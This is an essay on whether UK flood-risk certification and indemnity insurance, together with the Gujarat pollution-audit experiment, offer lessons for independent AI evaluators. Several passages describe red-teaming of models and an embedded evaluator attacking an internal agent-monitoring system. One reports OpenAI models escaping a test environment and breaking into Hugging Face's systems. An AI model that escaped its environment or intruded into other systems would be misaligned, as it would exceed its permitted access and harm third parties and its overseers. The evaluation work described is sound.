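# Independence and professional indemnity insurance for AI evaluators: lessons from UK flood risk assessment

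## What flood risk assessors, AI evaluators and their insurers do

In the United Kingdom, a developer who wants to build on land that may flood usually has to send a flood risk assessment to the local planning authority, which grants or refuses permission. The assessment sets out how likely the site is to flood, whether building there would make flooding worse elsewhere, and what would reduce the risk. The developer hires the engineer who writes it. Some planning authorities accept the assessment only if a qualified engineer certifies it, a second, independent firm checks it, and professional indemnity (PI) insurance covers the work. The UK has no national licence for flood risk assessors.

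Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available, have also begun to bring in outside experts. These AI evaluators test or audit an AI system, or the company that built it, and report a conclusion that governments, customers and the public can rarely check themselves. Whether the flood arrangement could work for AI evaluators depends partly on how similar their job is to that of flood risk assessors.

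### The flood risk assessment

Rules differ between the nations of the UK, and those described here apply in England. A planning applicant needs a flood risk assessment for any development in Flood Zones 2 and 3, where the chance of flooding from rivers or the sea is medium or high. Sites of a hectare or more in Zone 1, where the chance is low, also need one, as do several smaller categories of development. According to the government guidance *Flood risk assessments*, the applicant will usually have to pay a specialist to do the assessment, though someone planning a house extension may be able to do it themselves. The planning authority may refuse an application if the assessment is missing or unsatisfactory.

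The developer pays for the report and gains most from one that lets the scheme go ahead, but the report also affects other people. The planning authority bases its decision on it, often with advice from the Environment Agency, the public body that oversees flood risk in England. Buyers who have never heard of the assessor may move in years later, and their mortgage lenders take the houses as security. Any water the new buildings displace ends up on neighbours' land.

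Under the guidance attached to the Environment Agency's *Flood Risk Assessment (FRA) template* (2025), the assessor starts with the site: its levels, its watercourses and defences, who will use the buildings, whether anyone will sleep on the ground floor, and how long the development will stand (for housing, planners assume at least a century). The assessor then considers the possible sources of flooding, which are rivers, the sea, surface runoff, sewers, groundwater, reservoirs and canals, and how they can combine, as when a high tide blocks the outfall of a river already full of rain.

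The assessor's main calculation is of the "design flood", the flood the development has to withstand. For rivers this is the flood with a 1% annual exceedance probability, meaning a 1 in 100 chance in any one year of a flood that bad or worse. For the sea the figure is 0.5%. If the annual chance for a river stayed at 1% for a hundred years, the chance of at least one such flood would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The annual chance will probably not stay at 1%, so the assessor adds an allowance for climate change over the building's life. The assessor then uses a hydraulic model, a computer simulation of how water moves along a channel and over the ground, to calculate the flood level in metres above Ordnance Datum, the national reference for heights.

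An assessor can start with the Environment Agency's own model rather than build one from scratch. But the Agency does not guarantee that its flood map is accurate, and warns that it does not design its models to assess other people's developments. Applicants have to check for themselves that a model is current, detailed enough for the site and in line with the latest climate allowances.

Once the assessor has a flood level, they work out how the development would change flood risk for others. Raising the land or building on it removes space that held floodwater, so the developer normally has to provide the same volume of storage at the same level nearby.

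Measures to reduce flood risk follow a fixed order: avoid, control, mitigate, manage. Avoidance includes the Sequential Test, a search for reasonably available sites with a lower flood risk. If the test applies and the scheme fails it, the authority should refuse permission, even if the assessor can show that the buildings would be safe. Control includes setting the height of the floors. Finished floors should normally be at least 600 mm above the average ground level, the adjacent road level or the estimated river or sea flood level, whichever is highest. The margin may be reduced to 300 mm if the assessor is very sure of the flood level, and may have to be more than 600 mm if the estimate is poor.

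Some risk, called residual risk, remains after all this. Defences can breach, culverts can block, and a flood can exceed the design flood, so no competent assessment concludes that a site in a floodplain will stay dry. The assessor has to work through the 0.1% flood with climate change added, and has to describe the consequences of failed defences without discounting them for being unlikely. Warnings, escape routes and an upstairs refuge address the residual risk.

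### Professional indemnity insurance

Engineers, surveyors, architects and accountants buy PI insurance to cover their legal liability for negligent advice or services. In English law, a claimant in negligence must show that the professional owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take care towards them), that the work fell short of reasonable skill and care, and that this caused the loss. Reasonable skill and care is the standard of a competent member of the profession. A client can usually also sue under the contract, where the standard is normally the same.

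In an invented example, ten houses are to be built beside a river. With climate change, the design flood would reach 12.40 m, which is higher than the ground and the road, so the floors should be 600 mm above that level, at 13.00 m. The assessor instead copies the present-day flood level of 11.70 m from the wrong column of the model output, and the builder sets the floors at 12.30 m. The 700 mm error is more than the 600 mm margin can absorb. Eight years later the river rises to 12.40 m and leaves 100 mm of water in every house. The developer spends £1.2 million on repairs and claims the money from the assessor.

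A competent engineer would have read the right column, so this is negligence and the insurance covers it. If the assessor had read the right column and the river had risen to 13.20 m, a worse flood than the design event, the houses would still have flooded, but the assessor would have done nothing wrong and the insurer would owe nothing. Or the assessor might have used the best available model with proper checks, and a later survey might have shown the model to be 700 mm out for a reason no competent engineer would have spotted. The report would then be materially wrong but not negligent, so the insurer would again owe nothing.

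A PI insurer pays for flood damage only if the assessor is legally liable for it, whereas a buildings insurer pays regardless of who was at fault. If the assessor guaranteed in the contract that the houses would never flood, PI insurance would probably not cover that guarantee, because policies commonly exclude liability that goes beyond reasonable skill and care.

PI insurance is normally claims-made, which means it covers claims made during the policy year, whenever the work was done. In the example, the relevant policy is the one in force in year eight, which may be with a different insurer from the one the firm had when it wrote the report. A firm that closes in year five needs run-off cover, which is insurance kept in force after work has stopped. Without it, the developer can claim only against whatever assets the firm left behind. Firms also have to tell their insurer promptly about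 any problem that might lead to a claim, and they cannot buy cover for a problem they already know about.

The policy's limit and excess determine how much of a claim the insurer pays. The excess is the part of each claim that the firm bears itself. If a claim is for £1.2 million and the policy has a £1 million limit and a £10,000 excess, the firm pays the first £10,000, the insurer pays the next £1 million, and the firm pays the remaining £190,000. If a second developer claims over a different site in the same year, an each-and-every-claim limit provides another £1 million, but an aggregate limit, which caps the total for all the year's claims, is already used up. Policies often treat several claims arising from one mistake as a single claim, so ten house-buyers complaining about the same wrong figure might have to share one limit.

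Exclusions narrow the cover further. Policies typically exclude dishonesty, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers now exclude AI-related harms altogether.

### AI evaluation

Outside evaluators of frontier AI mostly examine the model itself. They measure capabilities, such as how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and increasingly propensities, such as whether it tends to deceive. Some test safeguards by trying to persuade a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The usual tools are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which skilled people attack the system to find failures. Neither can establish that a model is safe because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst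 the model might do.

A flood assessor can get the design level wrong, but everyone agrees that the level is for the 1% flood. AI evaluators also have no equivalent agreed standard. Brundage and colleagues found that organisations differ substantially over what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk, and often don't write down the criteria for a pass or a fail.

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and classifies 68% of those evaluations as internal. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that dedicated safety capacity outside the developers was concentrated in a few specialist non-profits and government-backed institutes, with probably no more than a few hundred full-time staff.

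Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Companies range from small specialists to very large consultancies. Apollo Research, a specialist known for its work on deceptive behaviour in models, announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It cited growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and also set up a separate team to sell safety products (Apollo Research, 2026). Accenture, one of the large consultancies, now evaluates Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. The largest government body is the UK's AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year; its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,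 has far fewer resources. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

AI evaluators have mostly had limited access to the models they test. Usually it is "black-box" access, which means they send inputs to the model over an interface and study the outputs. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and "white-box" access includes its internal parameters. Evaluators may also ask for training data, internal documents or a version without safeguards. They seldom get much of this, and they rarely have more than a few weeks for testing, often only days. Each evaluator negotiates a separate, confidential contract with each developer. Yet frontier companies increasingly rely on the results when they judge whether a model is safe to deploy, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI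 Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer arrangement that appeared during 2026, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. In the first such assessment, in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they could not query the model involved. By October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent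 evaluators* (2026).

Even then, the developer controls some of what is published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had been made. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the grounds for METR's judgement and have to trust METR on them.

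*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluations that a developer agrees to from those it commissions and pays for, and notes that the developer controls the terms of both. Donations fund METR, which has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, although it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years.

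Evaluators have proposed some limits of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar embedded evaluators from being owned or governed by frontier companies, from having other significant business with them, and from taking any payment that depends on the findings, though they could still take an ordinary fee for the work.

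Little of this is compulsory yet. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or systems. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law does not require developers to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with room for up to five IVOs.

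A housebuilder and an AI company both choose the expert who writes the report, usually supply much of the information in it, and have the most to gain if it is favourable. The housebuilder also pays the expert, and the AI company sometimes does too. The people who rely on the report, such as house buyers and AI regulators, have no part in this arrangement. Some UK planning authorities therefore require a certificate, a check by a second firm and PI insurance. Would the same combination make an AI evaluator's report safer to rely on, and could an insurer price the risk of the evaluator's mistakes when not even the developer fully understands how the model works?

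## How some UK councils use certificates and insurance to vouch for flood risk assessments

No national law requires UK planning authorities to ask for certificates or insurance for flood risk assessments. The existing schemes are local, and the best documented are in Scotland, where councils have written them into their guidance for planning applicants. Cameron-Hann (2022), in *Flood Risk Assessment*, named eight Scottish councils that wanted an independent third party to check the work, and said there were others. Six wanted this for every development, while Edinburgh and West Lothian wanted it only for large ones.

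The councils differ over who may check assessments and how much their own engineers review afterwards. Some say nothing about insurance. Inverclyde's scheme is the closest thing to a model for AI evaluators because it combines a certificate from the assessment's author, a certificate from a second firm and a fixed sum of professional indemnity cover.

### The author's certificate in Inverclyde

Council officials described the scheme in a January 2016 committee report, and the rules have since changed a little. The March 2024 version, Inverclyde Council's *Flood Risk Assessment and Surface Water Management Assessment*, covers flood risk assessments and surface water management plans, which show how rain that falls on the site will drain away. Most of the certification rules are the same for both documents.

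The firm that wrote the assessment completes the first certificate. A senior member of its staff must sign it and hold chartered status from either the Chartered Institution of Water and Environmental Management (CIWEM) or the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE). These professional bodies award chartered status to members whose training and experience they have reviewed.

The signatory certifies that the firm used "reasonable professional skill and care" in seeking to meet the council's flood requirements and carry the results accurately into the drawings. They also confirm that the firm has the required professional indemnity cover. They must list the number and revision of every drawing, which ties the certificate to one version of the scheme.

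Under these arrangements, nobody guarantees that the houses will stay dry, or even that the flood level is correct. This is sensible, because professional indemnity insurance might well not cover such a guarantee.

The usefulness of such a certificate depends on the requirements it refers to, and Inverclyde's are detailed. For example, a new development may release rainwater no faster than 4.5 litres per second per hectare of roofs, roads and other hard surfaces, or the rate at which the undeveloped land would have shed it in a fairly ordinary storm, whichever is lower. The drains must hold the water from a 1-in-30-year storm, and water from a 1-in-200-year storm must stay on the site without endangering buildings, in both cases with an allowance for climate change. Engineers who calculate the storage by hand must assume that water leaves at only half the permitted rate, which increases the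 storage required.

Two competent engineers with the same drawings would probably agree on whether a scheme meets most of these rules. They might disagree about the flood level in the river next to it, which depends much more on judgement. A signature therefore gives the council more assurance about the drainage calculations than about the flood level. Most of what AI evaluators do depends on judgement even more than the flood level does, because they have no agreed thresholds to certify against.

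### The second firm's certificate

Inverclyde also requires an independent check of every assessment it receives. In 2016 the checker had to come from a "totally independent" organisation, while the 2024 guidance refers to an organisation separate from the author's. The checker states whether they have looked at the flood risk assessment, the surface water plan or both, and a senior chartered member of the checking firm signs an independent check certificate.

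The checker's form closely follows the wording of the author's certificate. Its signature block is still for the principal of the organisation "responsible for the design", which is the firm whose work is being checked. Someone seems to have copied this line across and forgotten to change it.

Under the 2016 scheme, the checker confirmed that the author had used a suitable method and covered the relevant risks, but was not responsible for checking the calculations. The certification section of the 2024 version omits that exemption, but contains no instruction to redo the calculations. The checker now certifies that their firm used skill and care to make sure the assessment meets the requirements and matches the drawings, and has to judge how much recalculation that takes.

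In the invented example of the ten houses, the assessor copied the flood level from the wrong column. A checker who reviewed only the choice of model, the climate allowance and the list of flood sources could have approved that report in good faith, but comparing the report with the model output would probably have revealed the mistake within an hour.

Requiring the checker to belong to a separate organisation is also a fairly weak test of independence. The certification rules do not cover who picks the checker, what the checker earns from the author's firm for other work, or whether two consultancies may regularly check each other's reports. The author submits the assessment and the certificates to the council together, so the check is finished before any official sees the file. A checker who objected too often might lose work.

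The council's planning department receives the certificates, and the Head of Service endorses them. Applicants must agree any departure from the standards beforehand and record it on the certificate. Construction cannot start until the council has endorsed everything, but the author's firm remains responsible for the design.

### Five million pounds of cover

Inverclyde Council requires professional indemnity cover of £5 million for each and every claim. It will consider less cover for small sites. The sums are the same as in 2016.

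| Cover for each claim | Number of houses | Watercourse | Value of the development |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | Any | Any | Any |
| £3 million | Up to 5 | On the site or right beside it | Under £3 million |
| £1 million | Up to 5 | None within 50 m | Under £1 million |

The lower levels also depend on whether drainage ponds could endanger any homes. The guidance joins this condition to the one about watercourses with "and/or". Taken literally, this means a site with a stream running past it could qualify for the £1 million level as long as its ponds endangered no homes. The council is very unlikely to have meant this, and it can refuse to apply the rule that way because it has the final say over any reduction.

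The development in the example has ten houses, so it would need the full £5 million, which is more than enough to cover the developer's £1.2 million claim.

The lower levels depend partly on the value of the development, which is a poor guide to the damage a bad assessment could do. Five cheap houses on raised ground could push floodwater into a street of expensive ones, or into a factory. The condition about watercourses covers some of these cases, but it doesn't depend on what lies downstream.

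A harder problem is showing that the cover will last. The firm has to supply a copy of its policy, an insurance certificate, and evidence that its premiums are paid and up to date "for a minimum of 10 years", but PI policies normally run for a year at a time. On the day of the planning application, the firm can prove that it has cover, and perhaps that it had cover in the past, but it can only promise to renew for the next ten years. The insurance rule doesn't set a later date for the firm to show its policy again. In the example, the flood came in year eight, when the council's copy of the policy would have been seven years out of date.

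It is also unclear whether the checker must be insured. The rule requires that PI cover "is maintained" without specifying which firm must maintain it, and only the author's certificate has a line for insurance. If the author's firm had closed and the checker had also been negligent, a claimant with a good case against the checker might find that no insurance policy covers the claim.

### Why Inverclyde wanted the scheme

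The 2016 report justified the scheme by citing officers' time, cost and accountability. These are good reasons for a small council. Checking a hydraulic model requires a specialist, and a council that relies on outside checkers can employ fewer specialists. The developer, who stands to profit from the permission, pays for the check instead, and two named engineers stake their professional standing on the work.

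None of these is evidence that the assessments got better. To support that claim, officials relied on a statement about Glasgow and South Lanarkshire and gave no measured outcome, such as the number of errors that checkers had caught. Councillors had grounds to expect savings but very little evidence about whether fewer houses would flood.

### Where other Scottish councils draw the line

City of Edinburgh Council's *Flood Risk and Surface Water Management Plan Requirements* (2023) contains certificates worded almost identically to Inverclyde's, except that they leave out the insurance. Authors must be chartered, as in Inverclyde, but Edinburgh asks for a second firm only for major developments, which in housing means 50 or more homes or a site of more than 2 hectares. People altering their own homes do not need certificates.

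Edinburgh's flood team examines planning applications and decides whether the developer has dealt with flood risk properly, but it does not check the calculations. So for an estate of 40 homes on a small site, only staff at the firm that produced the calculations are certain to have checked them.

The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA), Scotland's counterpart to the Environment Agency, provides another safeguard. According to its *Technical flood risk guidance for stakeholders*, SEPA audits the data, method and conclusions of assessments it receives for applications that raise river or coastal flooding issues. It might not audit an assessment for an estate whose main problem is rain running off a hillside.

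Fife Council does almost the reverse. Under its *Design Guidance on Flooding and Surface Water Drainage Requirements* (2025), someone from a different company than the author's must check the flood risk assessment for a smaller, "local" development, and the council's own engineers do not look at it unless the site is next to a sensitive watercourse. For a major development, the council's engineers do look at the assessment, and the checker may be a colleague of the author who took no part in the work.

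| Council | Estate of 40 homes on a small site | Estate of 60 homes | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverclyde Council | Second firm checks | Second firm checks | £5 million for each claim, confirmed by the author |
| City of Edinburgh Council | No second firm; council team reviews, but not the calculations | Second firm checks; council team reviews, but not the calculations | None on the certificates |
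| Fife Council | Second firm checks; council engineers look only if the site is by a sensitive watercourse | Checker may be the author's colleague; council engineers review | Checker's firm supplies a copy of its policy |

Fife seems to use the second firm in place of its own engineers, and to need it less once those engineers are involved. Edinburgh uses the second firm as an extra precaution where a mistake would affect the most homes. Edinburgh's approach makes more sense for catching the most damaging errors, and Fife's for saving the engineers' time for the cases that need them. A government that wanted certificates from AI evaluators would have to make the same choice. It could use them so that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute didn't have to examine a model itself, or to give the institute another opinion on models it was going to test anyway.

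Fife is stricter than Inverclyde about the checker's liability. The checking engineer's company accepts liability by signing the certificate, and must supply a copy of its PI policy. This closes the gap in Inverclyde's paperwork. It probably also makes the check more thorough, since a firm that can be sued for what it missed has a reason to examine the model output.

Fife has also loosened its rules. In 2022 Cameron-Hann listed it among the councils that wanted third-party certification for all developments. Its November 2025 guidance introduced different requirements for major and local developments, and gave major ones the option of using a colleague instead. Inverclyde, by contrast, dropped the sentence that excused its checkers from checking calculations. Because councils are changing their rules in different directions, an engineer who works in several of them has to look up the current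 rules each time.

Glasgow has changed less. Swinbanks (2025), in *Glasgow City Council*, reports that the council still follows guidance from 2017 and requires an independent check of any flood risk assessment before the developer submits it. Homes with ground-floor bedrooms must be assessed against a flood with a 1 in 500 chance in any year, while assessors elsewhere in Scotland generally use a 1 in 200 chance plus climate change, so a checker has to know the local standard as well as the engineering.

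Other councils use forms that vary in name and number. West Lothian Council's *Flooding and Drainage* (2018) has one form for the author and another for a "third party audit check". Planning guidance from Aberdeen City Council also includes compliance certificates, as does Dundee City Council's *Surface Water Drainage Design and Flood Risk Assessment Requirements* (2020). Angus Council's *Technical Guidance for Developers and Regulators* (2023) includes a self-certification form.

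### England and Wales rely on public reviewers

England has national guidance on what an assessment must contain but leaves the choice of author to the applicant. *National flood risk standing advice for local planning authorities* gives planning officers a checklist for reviewing assessments. It says assessors should explain when and why the flood data they used was produced, and what its limitations are. It has no rules about the author's qualifications or professional indemnity insurance.

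Wales has its own planning policy, but Cameron-Hann (2026) states in *Can I Write My Own Flood Risk Assessment?* that no statute in either England or Wales requires a qualified professional to write the assessment. The article appears on the website of a consultancy that sells these assessments, so the claim is more believable because it runs against the firm's commercial interest. Cameron-Hann also warns that if an assessment is weak, the Environment Agency is likely to object or the planning authority to refuse the application.

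That threat of refusal serves much the same purpose as certificates do in Inverclyde. In England, planning authorities must consult the Environment Agency about any development within 20 metres of a main river and about most development in Flood Zone 3, where the risk is highest. For major developments with surface water drainage, they must consult the lead local flood authority, usually the county or unitary council. Housing developments count as major from 10 homes, so an estate of 40 would get a specialist public review of its drainage in England, while Edinburgh's review would leave out the calculations.

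Smaller schemes away from rivers often get no specialist review. The planning officer works through the standing advice and may have no training in hydraulics. An officer can notice that an assessment leaves out groundwater, but is less likely to notice that a flood level came from the wrong column of a table.

A public reviewer does not depend on the developer for future work, which is an advantage over Inverclyde's checkers. But if the reviewer misses an error, the planning rules do not ensure that the assessment's author has insurance. Many consultancies carry PI cover anyway because their clients ask for it, but a homeowner who wrote their own assessment would be very unlikely to have any.

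The cost of the work may explain why England has not gone further. Cameron-Hann says a professional assessment for a typical residential application costs between £500 and £1,500. Even the lowest level of cover in Inverclyde, £1 million, is more than 600 times the top of that range. A second firm's fee could add substantially to the cost of a house extension, which is perhaps why Edinburgh leaves homeowners out of its scheme.

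### Chartered engineers and reservoir engineers

The Scottish schemes rely heavily on the signatory being chartered. The ICE's code of conduct requires members to take on only work they are competent to do and to have full regard for the public interest, and the ICE can discipline members who break it. An engineer who signs a careless certificate therefore risks a claim on their firm's insurance and also their career, which insurance doesn't cover.

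However, a civil engineer may have earned chartered status by designing bridges, and Inverclyde's certification rules do not require any experience of flood work. The requirement that Cameron-Hann quoted in 2022 did include experience in flood risk and drainage, as well as membership of a professional body. Without such a condition, the council depends on engineers to be honest about the limits of what they know.

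The rules for reservoir safety are stricter. Under the Reservoirs Act 1975, which applies in England and Wales, the government appoints engineers to specialist panels for terms of up to five years, after consulting the ICE. The owner of a large reservoir must have a panel engineer inspect it at least once every ten years. The inspector cannot be the owner's employee, the engineer who was responsible for building the reservoir, or that engineer's business partner, employer or colleague. If the inspector recommends safety measures, the owner is legally required to carry them out.

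Inverclyde requires only a separate firm, while under the Act, independence also depends on the inspector's past involvement with the structure and business ties to the people who built it. The state also decides who is competent, whereas the Scottish councils leave that to the professional bodies. But the owner still chooses an inspector from the panel and pays the fee, so the inspector still has a reason to please the owner. The main protections are that the owner cannot choose anyone outside the panel and that inspectors must reapply when their term ends.

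There are far fewer frontier AI developers than British reservoirs, so a government could afford to vet every evaluator. Choosing the criteria would be harder. Engineers have built dams for centuries and can learn from a long record of failures, but the methods for testing whether a model will deceive its users are only a few years old.

### Whether certified assessments are any better

If certificates and insurance made assessments more accurate, checkers would probably be sending reports back, or certified developments would be flooding less often than others. Inverclyde's 2016 report included no figures on either. Researchers should be able to compare flooding between councils, since neighbouring authorities have different rules and floods cross their boundaries, but it would take many years for enough of the new houses to face a serious flood. Counting the corrections that checkers ask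 for would be quicker and cost very little.

City of Edinburgh Council's internal auditors gave its flood work their highest rating, "Substantial Assurance", in *Flooding and Surface Water Management* (2025). They looked at strategy, watercourse maintenance, readiness for floods and risk management. On planning, they noted that the flood team has an advisory role and that applicants have guidance to follow. They reported no test of the certificates and did not examine whether the assessments were right. The rating is therefore evidence that Edinburgh runs its flood defences well, but it provides almost no evidence about whether self-certification works.

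The auditors found a weakness in the council's own inspections of watercourses. Engineers carried them out and discussed the results with managers, but no manager formally reviewed and signed off the paperwork. In a sample, the engineers had either completed the necessary actions or noted them for later years, so the work seems to have been sound even without the sign-off. Similarly, a signature on a certificate does not guarantee that the work is sound.

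A flood risk assessment only helps if the builder follows it. Under the standing advice in England, planning authorities should make each protective measure a condition of the planning permission and specify it, for instance by giving the minimum floor level in metres, rather than telling the developer to follow the assessment. An inspector can then check the finished floor against that level. Edinburgh does not support planning conditions for flood risk, because a problem may turn out to have no solution after permission has been granted. It wants flood risk dealt with before it grants permission, and developers may have to certify a scheme again if they later make a change that affects flooding, even one as small as moving a manhole.

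Inverclyde makes the author's firm responsible for seeing that the finished works match the design. For any part of the development the council will take over, the developer must submit drawings of what was built and a camera survey of all the drains. Fife has a form for confirming that the builder constructed the drainage to current best practice.

Even after two chartered engineers have certified a floor level, one council department might not pass it on to another, and the official who inspects the building might not have read the flood risk assessment. In Scotland, a developer needs both planning permission and a building warrant, which is approval under the building regulations. One respondent to a survey in the Scottish Government's *Building standard 3.3* research pointed out that a council can grant either without the other, and thought a more cohesive process would help.

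## Deciding who chooses and pays the evaluator

In the Scottish schemes, the developer pays for both the flood risk assessment and the independent check of it. If an AI regime copied them, the AI company would hire two evaluators where it now hires one. Whether the second evaluator would make the first one's assessment more trustworthy depends on what might be biasing them, and "conflict of interest" covers several problems.

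### Conflicts that a second check leaves in place

A developer that expects trouble can look for an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. A strict evaluator may soften because it wants to write the same client's report next year. It may also have advised on the work it is assessing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps to design an AI company's safety controls, then tests them and issues a favourable report. The evaluator and the developer may share investors, or staff may move between them. The evaluator also needs the developer's permission to access the model, so a critical report this year could mean less access next year.

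A second evaluator deals well with the problem of advice if it had no part in designing the controls, because it then has no work of its own to defend. It can also deal with shared investors and staff, as long as the rules cover those links and someone checks for them. Inverclyde's rule requires only a separate organisation, so it might allow two evaluators with the same backer.

The check does much less to address leniency, repeat work and access if the developer also chooses and pays the checker. Suppose three of ten evaluators would pass an unsafe model, and the developer knows which three. If the developer picks both the evaluator and the checker, the model is certain to pass. If a public body drew one evaluator by lot and there was no checker, the model would have a 30% chance of passing. If the developer picked the evaluator and the public body drew the checker by lot from the other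 nine, the chance would be 2 in 9, or about 22%. If the public body drew both by lot, it would be 1 in 15, or about 7%.

Real developers can't be so sure which evaluators are lenient, but they can read evaluators' published reports and ask around. So one evaluator chosen by someone else may well be more useful than two chosen by the developer. Most of the benefit comes from taking the choice of checker away from the developer, which is a fairly small change to the Scottish model.

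A second check may even make the access problem slightly worse, because the developer then has two firms that depend on its goodwill.

Existing AI evaluators have different combinations of these conflicts. METR has no fee to lose, but developers could withdraw the access and free model use that its work depends on. A developer might buy both evaluations and safety products from Apollo Research. Accenture has a large partnership with Anthropic, so a harsh finding would put far more at risk than one fee. Outsiders therefore have to take these evaluators' independence partly on trust, although none of this shows that any of them has softened a finding.

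### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when clients no longer control who audits them or what the auditor is paid comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in Gujarat, western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

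Gujarat had required pollution audits since 1996. Every year, a plant with high pollution potential hired an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for an inaccurate report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

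Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample. For the lower price, auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements and making up the numbers.

All 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions entered the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the existing one. Under the reform, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers chose at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not audit this class of plant, visited unannounced, typically about ten days later, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.

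In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, which the researchers judged by how far the auditors' readings differed from the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system and found that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The figures were worse for dust from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

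The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, though about one reading in twenty was still a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm reported a reading as compliant 18 percentage points less often at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one, so it is unlikely that the reform worked simply by attracting more honest firms.

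Average pollution was also lower at the reformed plants. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations below the average at plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the result comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

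The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed the behaviour of the plants most likely to be penalised. If no regulator will act on evaluators' reports about AI models, more honest reports may not make the models much safer.

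### Applying the experiment to AI evaluators

Every reformed plant received all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the results. Two comparisons give some clues, but neither was randomised, and something else might explain them. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks.

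Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and raising the fee without checking the work lets the auditor keep the extra money. A government that adopted only random assignment for AI evaluators should not expect to cut false reports by 80%.

The auditors in Gujarat were also measuring something with an established test. Two technicians who sample the same chimney by the same method should get similar numbers, and if one technician's readings are consistently lower and always just under the limit, dishonesty is the likely explanation. An AI evaluator can be honest and still miss a dangerous capability because nobody has a good test for it. Changing who pays removes a reason to bias the results but doesn't improve the tests.

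Back-checks are harder to copy for red-teaming than for benchmarks. A second team can rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model and check whether the score is the same. But two competent red teams may well find different failures, so a difference between their reports is weak evidence that either was careless.

Alternatively, a public body could train a model with a known hidden defect, mix it in with the models it sends out for testing, and pay evaluators partly by whether they found the defect. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea in a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), about a contract in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports the change. Hiding a defect would measure competence as well as honesty, but it would be difficult to do with embedded evaluators, who know whose model they have.

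The number of assessments matters too. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor in Gujarat who made up ten readings had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked. An AI evaluator that completes two large assessments a year would have only a 36% chance of having either of them rechecked. A regulator would therefore probably have to recheck most or all of them. Rechecking all of them would be similar to Inverclyde's rule that every assessment needs a second firm, except that the regulator would choose the firm.

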